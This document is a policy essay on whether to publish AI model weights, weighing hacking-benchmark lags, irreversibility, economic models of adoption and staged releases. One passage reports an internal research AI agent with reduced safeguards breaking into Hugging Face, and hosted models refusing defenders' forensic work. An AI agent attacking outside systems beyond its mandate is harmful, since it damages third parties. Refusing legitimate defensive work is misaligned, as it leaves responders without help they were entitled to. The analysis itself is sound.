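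What a release permanently adds depends heavily on what was already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes OpenAI's pre-release tests of gpt-oss. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Two open models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Gpt-oss therefore added little to what people could already find out, but OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

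For someone with bad intentions, a closed model is an imperfect substitute for an open one, because the closed model's provider can step in. The better baseline for judging misuse risk is the strongest model that people can already use without such oversight, which will usually be another open model.

Each published model becomes part of the baseline against which developers judge the marginal risk of the next one. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, all ten can truthfully describe their marginal risk as small, even though the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide to what a whole industry should do, although it is useful for judging what one developer's decision changes.

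### How far open models trail

The strength of the objection depends on how soon a substitute arrives. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for hacking skills by comparing open models with the closed models that had reached the same level earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models trailed by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

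The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software works. They range from problems for a technically minded beginner to a few that normally require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model five months older.

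The higher figure comes from longer exercises. In one, called The Last Ones, a model must break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune the tests to bring out their best performance.

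The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately, downloading the weights and running the model on its own cloud servers. One benchmark measured how far the model got towards a working attack when given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Another consisted of 285 hacking puzzles. CAISI combined these with older benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts it about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

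Both institutes thus got a figure of four months, using largely different tests. The same measurements also show how much can change in that time. On the browser benchmark, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, while Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, earned 57%. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring.

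Kimi K3 soon closed part of the gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leaders, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. On the browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about half the cases. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on a different benchmark of long operations from the security company Irregular. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 has now solved parts of it too.

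The newest figures measure general ability. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a public closed model first matching its score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

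| Measured by | What they measured | Open model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
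| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These numbers don't show a steady trend. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. AISI's comparison with 2025 has this weakness, since it relies on its older tasks. All these lags start from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time its developer had it in private.

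### What one developer's restraint can change

Suppose a company with a leading closed model decides never to publish its weights. If open models continue to trail closed ones by as much as they have recently, people will be able to download a comparable model within about half a year. Withholding the weights would therefore mostly delay free access to the capability rather than prevent it.

The delay is often even shorter when an open developer holds back, because what counts then is the gap to the next open developer. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai published it on 16 June 2026. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3, which was better at hacking, by 27 July. Had Z.ai kept GLM-5.2 to itself, the world would have waited about six weeks for a stronger replacement. (The wait might have been somewhat longer, since open developers learn from one another's releases.)

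Delay still has value. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to look for weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards. What is lost through a release is therefore often a few months of preparation rather than permanent safety from the capability.

Developers can delay a capability's release for longer if they hold back together. Suppose four developers could publish equally capable models in January, March, April and December. If the first holds back alone, the capability arrives in March, two months late. If the first two hold back, it arrives in April, and if the first three do, it arrives in December. Most of the eleven-month delay depends on the third developer also holding back. At present nothing binds developers to coordinate. As *Beyond the Binary* observes, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that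 another considers too dangerous to release.

The same example shows that premise 1 is strongest for the first release at a given level of capability. That release ends the joint hold for everyone, and no later agreement can restore it. A developer who then publishes a second model of the same strength gives up control over its own copies but takes away almost none of society's options. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a release that would clearly exceed every open model before it.

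### Obsolescence and adaptation

Even without a substitute, much of the danger from a release might fade over time, although the files are permanent. People move on to newer models, and defenders learn to stop the attacks that the old one made possible.

Released models become obsolete for ordinary users, who have little reason to keep one once a better one is available. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough to get past a particular target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were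 new, so a model some way behind the frontier is good enough for such work.

An older model can remain useful for attacks simply because it is cheap to run against many badly protected targets. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

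A published model may also become more dangerous after its release, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro without any special precautions solved 90.5%. Few groups could afford training on that scale. But K3's weights were public, so a test of K3 in July could not have set an upper limit on how capable someone might later make it.

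The case for adaptation has better evidence. The NCSC said in November that established security practice still works, and that AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics. The attacks came faster and more persistently, but the tools gave a typical attacker no new capabilities. An organisation can therefore protect itself by fixing its known weaknesses, even if no model is recalled.

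According to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), "tech on the cheap" has left many British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. Defenders may also be slower than attackers to use AI. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders could not yet use it as freely. At that point, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC was reporting such a rise. Patches protect only those who install them, and a downloaded model stays available to attackers however long installation takes.

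The reassurance about old weaknesses may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that this exercise has no planted flaw, whereas The Last Ones contains a deliberate route for the attacker to find. The NCSC now advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. If open models reached this level 4 to 7 months after December, defenders would need to adapt by some time between April and July 2027. Many of them are still fixing problems that are years old.

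### Harms that adaptation cannot repair

Adaptation prevents later attacks but does not undo the harm from earlier ones. A company can restore its computers from backups and a bank can refund its customers, but nobody can make stolen medical records private again or bring back a patient who died because a hospital's systems were down.

Defenders' ability to adapt limits the damage more when harm builds up gradually than when it comes all at once. Suppose attackers with a new tool cause 10 units of damage a month until defenders adapt. If that takes six months, the total is 60, and adapting in three months would halve it. Now suppose the tool instead enables a single event that causes 1,000 units of damage. If the event happens in the first month, what defenders learn from it comes too late to prevent most of the loss.

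Cyberattacks are mostly of the first kind, though an attack on a power grid could come close to the second. A pandemic is the clearest example of the second. Once a pathogen made with a model's help is spreading from person to person, deleting every copy of the model's weights would not slow it down. Vaccines and treatments can limit later deaths, but developing and producing them takes far longer than sending out a software patch, which a company can do overnight, and people die in the meantime.

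Hosted access does not rule out such a harm, because a single user whom the provider fails to notice could be enough to cause it. But the provider can act on warning signs, such as a customer who keeps asking about the same pathogen, and nobody can do that once the weights are published. The loss of the developer's powers therefore matters a great deal for this kind of harm, even if the model will be out of date in a year.

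Existing measurements give little indication of how close open models are to that point. The four-month lag applies to hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But the test didn't score whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how much they would help someone trying to make a weapon.

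### Removing dangerous skills before publication

Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data to keep the model from properly learning dangerous skills. They do this instead of relying on trained refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove.

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The company removed the security content from both and kept the general programming tasks.

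It then compared the model with a version that had not undergone these removals. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
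| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they cancelled fewer than 10 of the 57 points that the score would otherwise have gained over K3. Maier considers the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. The effect was probably limited because writing an attack draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a company can't remove all of a model's ability to write attacks without damaging its ability to program. Removal may work better in biology, because a general-purpose assistant has less need for detailed knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

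Moonshot said that open weights should not extend the absolute limit of hacking ability, but it did not aim to make the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This marginal-risk standard has the moving baseline described above, so the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable to publish rises as closed models improve.

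Moonshot's removals had a limited effect because attackers can use the rival model in the table instead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes that model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, as open too, and it solved 85.7% of the tasks, the highest score of any open model on this test. Without the removals, the best open model would have solved 90.5%. The removals therefore lowered the best result available to attackers by about 5 points, and only until another developer publishes a stronger model.

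## What can be learned by waiting, by use and by releasing in steps

Premise 3 is that decision-makers will know more later, but it doesn't specify how they will learn it. Testers may discover some of a model's dangers while its developer holds it back, which is learning by waiting. Other dangers may appear only once people use the model, which is learning by use. Holding the model back delays the discovery of these dangers as well as the harm from them. Economists have modelled AI both ways, and their advice differs mainly because they assume different kinds of learning.

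### A disaster that may never come

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the economic case for going slowly. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. An industry that has already switched may then be unable to switch back, and so keep causing damage. For example, they say it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

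Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance of a disaster, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without one, their estimate falls to about 13%, and after 40 to about 3%.

An industry should switch once the immediate gain is larger than the loss it risks by getting stuck. In symbols, it should switch if

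α*N* − *O* > *p* × λ × η × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − α)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the current quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *p* is the currently estimated probability of a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The bracket is the total future loss of an industry that is stuck. It adds the old technology's output, which the industry forgoes, to the amount by which the damage, *d* per unit of quality, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ convert these yearly losses into a present value.

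The delay comes entirely from irreversibility. If industries could always switch back, η would be zero and so would the right side. Each industry should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one, whatever the chance of a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the condition with a discount rate of 4%, an old technology that improves by 2% a year, and a 50% chance of being stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

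| Years without a disaster | Belief in a disaster | Industries that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Every industry should have switched after about 40 years with the slower technology, but only after almost 60 with the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the delay. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so an industry stuck with a fast-improving technology does more harm. And when a technology grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so waiting a few years loses little of the total. In the early years, the faster technology's lead can still outweigh these two effects, so the 20-year row shows slightly more adoption for it. The result holds only if damage exceeds the technology's output.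 For industries with smaller damage, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner.

If only one developer holds back a model, it gains months of waiting rather than decades, because open models have recently trailed closed ones by about half a year or less. At the learning rate in the example, six months without incident would lower the estimated probability of a disaster from 20% to 19.6%. A short delay is much more useful if testers actively look for the danger than if everyone waits to see whether something goes wrong.

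The most disputed assumption is that society learns at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave deliberate experiments to future work. The assumption fits poorly with their own example of schools, because a country that keeps language models out of its classrooms will learn little about how they affect its students.

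### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people find out about a harm only by adopting the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in time for the second period equals the share of society that adopts it in the first. Full adoption is therefore certain to expose a harm.

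Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. The chance of harm is 0.2, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

If people can abandon the technology later, everyone should adopt it at once. The first period is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average. By the second period everyone knows whether the technology is harmful, so they keep it only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and brings the total to 0.92. If nobody adopts it in the first period, society faces the same gamble one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

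For any chance of harm *p*, immediate full adoption is worth 1 − 4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*). This is positive up to *p* = 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39, whereas an analyst who ignored learning would stop at 0.25. Between those two figures, society should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether the technology is safe. (With benefit *b*, damage *d* and discount factor β, the general threshold is (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*). Gans's draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, but adding up the two periods gives a plus.)

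Now suppose that nobody who adopts the technology can give it up. A share *x* adopts it in the first period, and everyone else follows in the second unless a harm has come to light. The total is then

0.18 + 0.2*x* + 0.54*x*(1 − *x*)

The first term is what society gets if everyone waits until the second period, and the second term is what early adopters gain in the first period. The last term is the value of a warning. The technology has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, and if it is, people notice with probability *x*. The 1 − *x* who have not yet adopted it then avoid a net loss of 3. Multiplying 0.2 × 3 by the discount factor gives the coefficient 0.54.

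The warning has no value if nobody adopts early, because nobody notices the harm, or if everyone does, because nobody is left to warn. The total is highest when about 69% adopt in the first period. Full adoption is best only up to a chance of harm of about 0.15. As the chance rises above that, the best share falls, reaching about 41% just below 0.29, and at 0.29 it drops to zero.

The next table uses the original chance of 0.2 throughout and changes only how people learn and whether they can go back.

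| Assumption | Nobody adopts at first | 69% adopt | Everyone adopts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, learning by use | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.92 | Everyone |
| Irreversible, learning by use | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 69% |
| Irreversible, tests certain to reveal the truth | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 | Nobody |
| Irreversible, no learning | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.38 | Everyone |

The best initial share ranges from nobody to everyone, even though the benefit, the damage and the chance of harm are the same in every row. So two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can still disagree about releasing it, if one thinks tests would expose the danger and the other thinks only use would.

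A developer who publishes weights can't limit the model's spread to 69%. People take up a published model gradually, but a warning doesn't stop the rest from downloading it, especially those who want to cause the harm it describes. The realistic choice is between releasing to nobody and releasing to everyone, and in both cases the warning has no value. If only use could reveal the danger, publishing would be better than holding back (0.38 against 0.18), and the option argument would give no reason to wait.

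Even imperfect tests can reverse this. In this example, holding back is better than full adoption if tests have more than about a 37% chance of finding a harm that exists. At about 47%, it is also better than letting 69% adopt and relying on use alone. In practice, the choice depends on whether testers are likely to reach such odds during a hold.

Better defences also reduce the need to find out about a danger, by either method. If they halve the damage, from 4 to 2, a warning spares each remaining person a net loss of only 1 instead of 3. Irreversible full adoption is then the best choice unless the chance of harm exceeds about 0.34.

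### Which dangers testers can find first

Gans's assumption fits harms that depend on how large numbers of people react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests can find a direct effect, such as students using a model to cheat, but not how schools, employers and students will adjust to it over a few years. A developer who waits six months is likely to learn little about these harms.

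Testers can learn much more in advance about whether a model helps an individual carry out a dangerous task. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. A developer could run the same kind of trial with an unreleased model and use the result to help decide whether to publish it. The trial would need only a laboratory, volunteers and a supervised connection to the developer's servers.

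The trial also shows how limited such knowledge can be. Its 153 participants are a large number for laboratory work, but a trial of that size could still miss a modest effect. The models were also more than half a year old when the results came out. A reassuring result for a mid-2025 model is weak evidence about a model from the end of 2026, so a developer who relied on such trials would have to repeat them for each major advance.

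*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast a laboratory should develop AI, includes this kind of decay. In one version, each unit of progress in capability makes half of what safety researchers know out of date. That weakens the case for studying first and building later, because knowledge acquired later has less time to go out of date. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive. But a laboratory that puts off its research is unprotected against the dangers that arise in the meantime. If knowledge keeps its full value and research is equally productive at every stage, studying first is best.

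Hacking involves both kinds of learning. Testers can measure whether a model writes a working attack, as AISI and CAISI do, without exposing anyone to it, but not how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how quickly the victims will respond. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, a fact no benchmark could have revealed.

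Such evidence from the field is often late and hard to trace to one model. A developer deciding whether to publish its next model could learn from the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks that defenders were struggling, but not how much its previous model had contributed. The provider of a hosted model sees far more of what its users do. A developer therefore learns least from use when its model runs on other people's machines, and by then it can no longer act on what it learns.

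When a model's weights are published, anyone can study its internals, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without them. Hosting restricts this kind of research. Developers can learn some of the same things before release, but they are less likely to anticipate what thousands of strangers will try. They can give outside researchers the weights under controlled conditions, or train the model on harmful tasks themselves to test how capable it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

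For the largest dangers, such as a pandemic, learning by use is a poor plan even if no other method works, because most of the damage is done by the time people discover the danger. Gans's formula takes this into account. If the possible damage is 100 times the benefit instead of four times, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is at most about 1.9%, even if society can abandon the technology. Without learning, the limit would be 1%. The prospect of learning by use therefore raises the acceptable chance of harm, but not enough to justify a substantial risk of catastrophe.

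### Releases in steps

Many people who want to learn from use still oppose releasing everything at once. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for experiments. After a test, the regulator would then use the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it.

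How much a trial reveals depends on its size and on who takes part. If 10% of society adopts the technology in Gans's example and no harm appears, the estimated probability of harm falls only from 20% to about 18%, because a trial that small would probably miss the harm even if it existed. A group of vetted security companies can find out what a model is able to do and start repairing the flaws it finds, but their behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals would do with it.

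OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce false news and spam. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but in February OpenAI published only a much smaller one, with 124 million. Two intermediate versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI published the largest version and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own replica of that version in August.

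Releasing GPT-2 in steps gave OpenAI and outside researchers nine months to study how convincing its text was and how to detect it. The steps gave weaker evidence about misuse, because people who had no use for a small, clumsy model might have found a use for the largest, and OpenAI could not see what anyone did with the downloaded files. GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than people feared, but the lack of known misuse of the smaller versions was only a modest reason to expect that.

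Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a harder test of a short hold. The company announced the model on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained it to find flaws, but its skill at turning them into working attacks went beyond what the designers had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser flaws that CAISI also used, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 32.2% for Kimi K3. The leading closed models scored between 76% and 78%.

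GLM-5.3 thus looked like a clear step beyond Kimi K3 in writing attacks, and a hold can preserve the most when a model is that kind of advance. During the two weeks, selected security partners tested the model for Z.ai in controlled environments, while paying customers could already use it on the company's servers. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

The evaluation's findings are much less clear. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the benchmark scores and acknowledges that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected", but it gives no findings from the two weeks. The new licence's one relevant condition is that organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This might improve safety at a few very large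 companies, but it does not affect criminals who run the model privately.

Two weeks is long enough to repeat benchmarks, try to break the safeguards and let partners repair some of the flaws the model has found. It is too short for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, or for much evidence of how attackers would use the model. The delay may have helped defenders even if Z.ai learned little, because software makers could install repairs in the meantime. That benefit comes from having time to prepare and does not depend on premise 3. The hold also had option value only if some possible result would have led Z.ai to stop or further delay publication. Z.ai set the length of the hold before the evaluation, and without published criteria outsiders can't tell whether it was prepared to extend it.

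### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator who wants developers to proceed in steps also faces the problem that developers usually know more about their models than the regulator does and have different incentives. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what rule works best in these circumstances, allowing for learning both by waiting and by use.

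In one model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both the passage of time and the scaling produce evidence about whether the technology is good or bad. The firm sees at least as much of this evidence as the regulator, and it captures a larger share of the gains, or bears a smaller share of the harm, than society does. The regulator could tax the firm, set a permanent ceiling or use a more complicated scheme.

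Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would itself scale the technology, given the evidence it has, and sets that as the cap. The firm may scale up to the cap without paying anything. The cap rises if the evidence is reassuring and stays the same if it is bad.

The reasoning has two parts. First, if the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. Second, and harder to show, a better-informed firm never leaves society worse off under the cap. A firm that stops short of the cap must have seen bad news or a reason to wait for more news. Because the firm is keener to scale up than society is, any reason that persuades the firm to slow down is also good enough for society.

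"Worst case" here means the worst case over what the firm might know and want. The regulator still weighs the technology's possible harms by their probability, so the rule is not a form of maximin. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later with a better rule, provided the number of possible levels is finite. That matters for a temporary restriction because firms have less reason to plan around a rule they expect the regulator to keep.

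The proof does not show that current limits are too loose. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They even think the 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models now looks premature, because later models have caused no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. Their model also has only one firm, so it does not cover a rival outside the regulator's reach who publishes something similar.

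A hosted service fits the model well. The provider can admit more customers, allow longer autonomous tasks or relax its filters as evidence comes in, and the regulator can cap each increase. Hosting is even safer than the model assumes, because the provider can reverse these steps. A developer can therefore host an AI system widely, watch for harm and publish the weights later. The main gap in the evidence would be how people behave once they can remove the safeguards.

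Publishing the weights takes the developer from controlled access to unlimited copying in one step. Because there is no level in between, the speed limit becomes the earliest date on which the developer may publish, and the regulator moves that date as evidence arrives. OpenAI's staged release in 2019 consisted of four permanent releases of four different models. A developer today could also publish weaker models before stronger ones and study the effects of each, but it could not take back a model once published, and it would have to learn from each release before a competitor published the next model.

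## Lasting costs of restriction, and whom it delays

Every hold or staged release leaves some people without the model for a while. According to Premise 2, this delay is tolerable because the developer can lift the restriction later. Critics reply that lifting it does not restore what people lost while they waited.

### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

Some benefits simply arrive late. A company that wants to use a withheld model to modernise its accounting software can do so six months later and end up with much the same software. If the project is worth 100 and the company discounts the future at 4% a year, the delay costs it about 2.

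Other benefits are permanently lost when a tool is delayed. Suppose a model would help hospitals catch dangerous drug interactions and save ten lives a month. If it were withheld for six months, 60 people would die whom it could have saved, and releasing it later would not undo those deaths. Such deaths are hard to document because medical records don't show which patients the tool would have saved.

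Restricting access to a model only delays some studies, but it prevents others entirely. While researchers wait, a grant may run out, a doctoral student may choose another topic, or the developer may retire the model before any outsider has examined it. Nobody keeps a list of the studies lost this way.

The best-documented case comes from computer security. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open models. OpenAI later traced most of the intrusion to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. As Commey recounts, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial hosted models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands, which the models' safeguards treated as part of an attack. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, whose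 weights Z.ai had published the month before. Because they ran it themselves, they also didn't have to send the evidence to another company.

The incident shows that a restriction got in defenders' way during an emergency, but not how much harm it did. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody has reported how long the refusals delayed the work. Some remedies do not require publishing weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode that providers could open to identified responders, with tamper-evident logs and a later review, or a vetted model that an operator keeps on its own machines. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted services and having a self-hosted model ready for work those services reject.

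Permanent losses like these count against waiting, but they don't refute the irreversibility asymmetry, because the developer can still publish the model afterwards. In the earlier two-period example, waiting remained the better choice until such a loss reached 4. In security work, a repair that comes three months late does little harm if no attacker has found the flaw by then, but a great deal if one has.

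### The flaws in PHP

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of the work on the language, gives its account of the history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

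In 2024, a developer fixing a problem found by an outside audit noticed the first signs of a flaw in PHP. If a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody then knew how to exploit this. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

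The discovery of a working attack ended the stalemate. The security company Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP on 30 July 2026, and one of its researchers reported the attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, a security team at Google, reported it on 24 August. Constantin writes in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said that it needed only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The Foundation made the repair its top security priority, and the patches came out 71 days after the first report.

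Secrecy broke down just before the planned release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after the company deleted it. The Foundation also says that Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting. The developers brought their own release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Amazon later found attempted attacks dating back to 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (2026).

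So far the damage seems to have been slight. Constantin's *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026) reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log of attacks on monitoring servers run by the company GreyNoise, lists 209,276 attempts in the week after the patches. The first success it lists came on 28 October, against a server that GreyNoise had left vulnerable on purpose.

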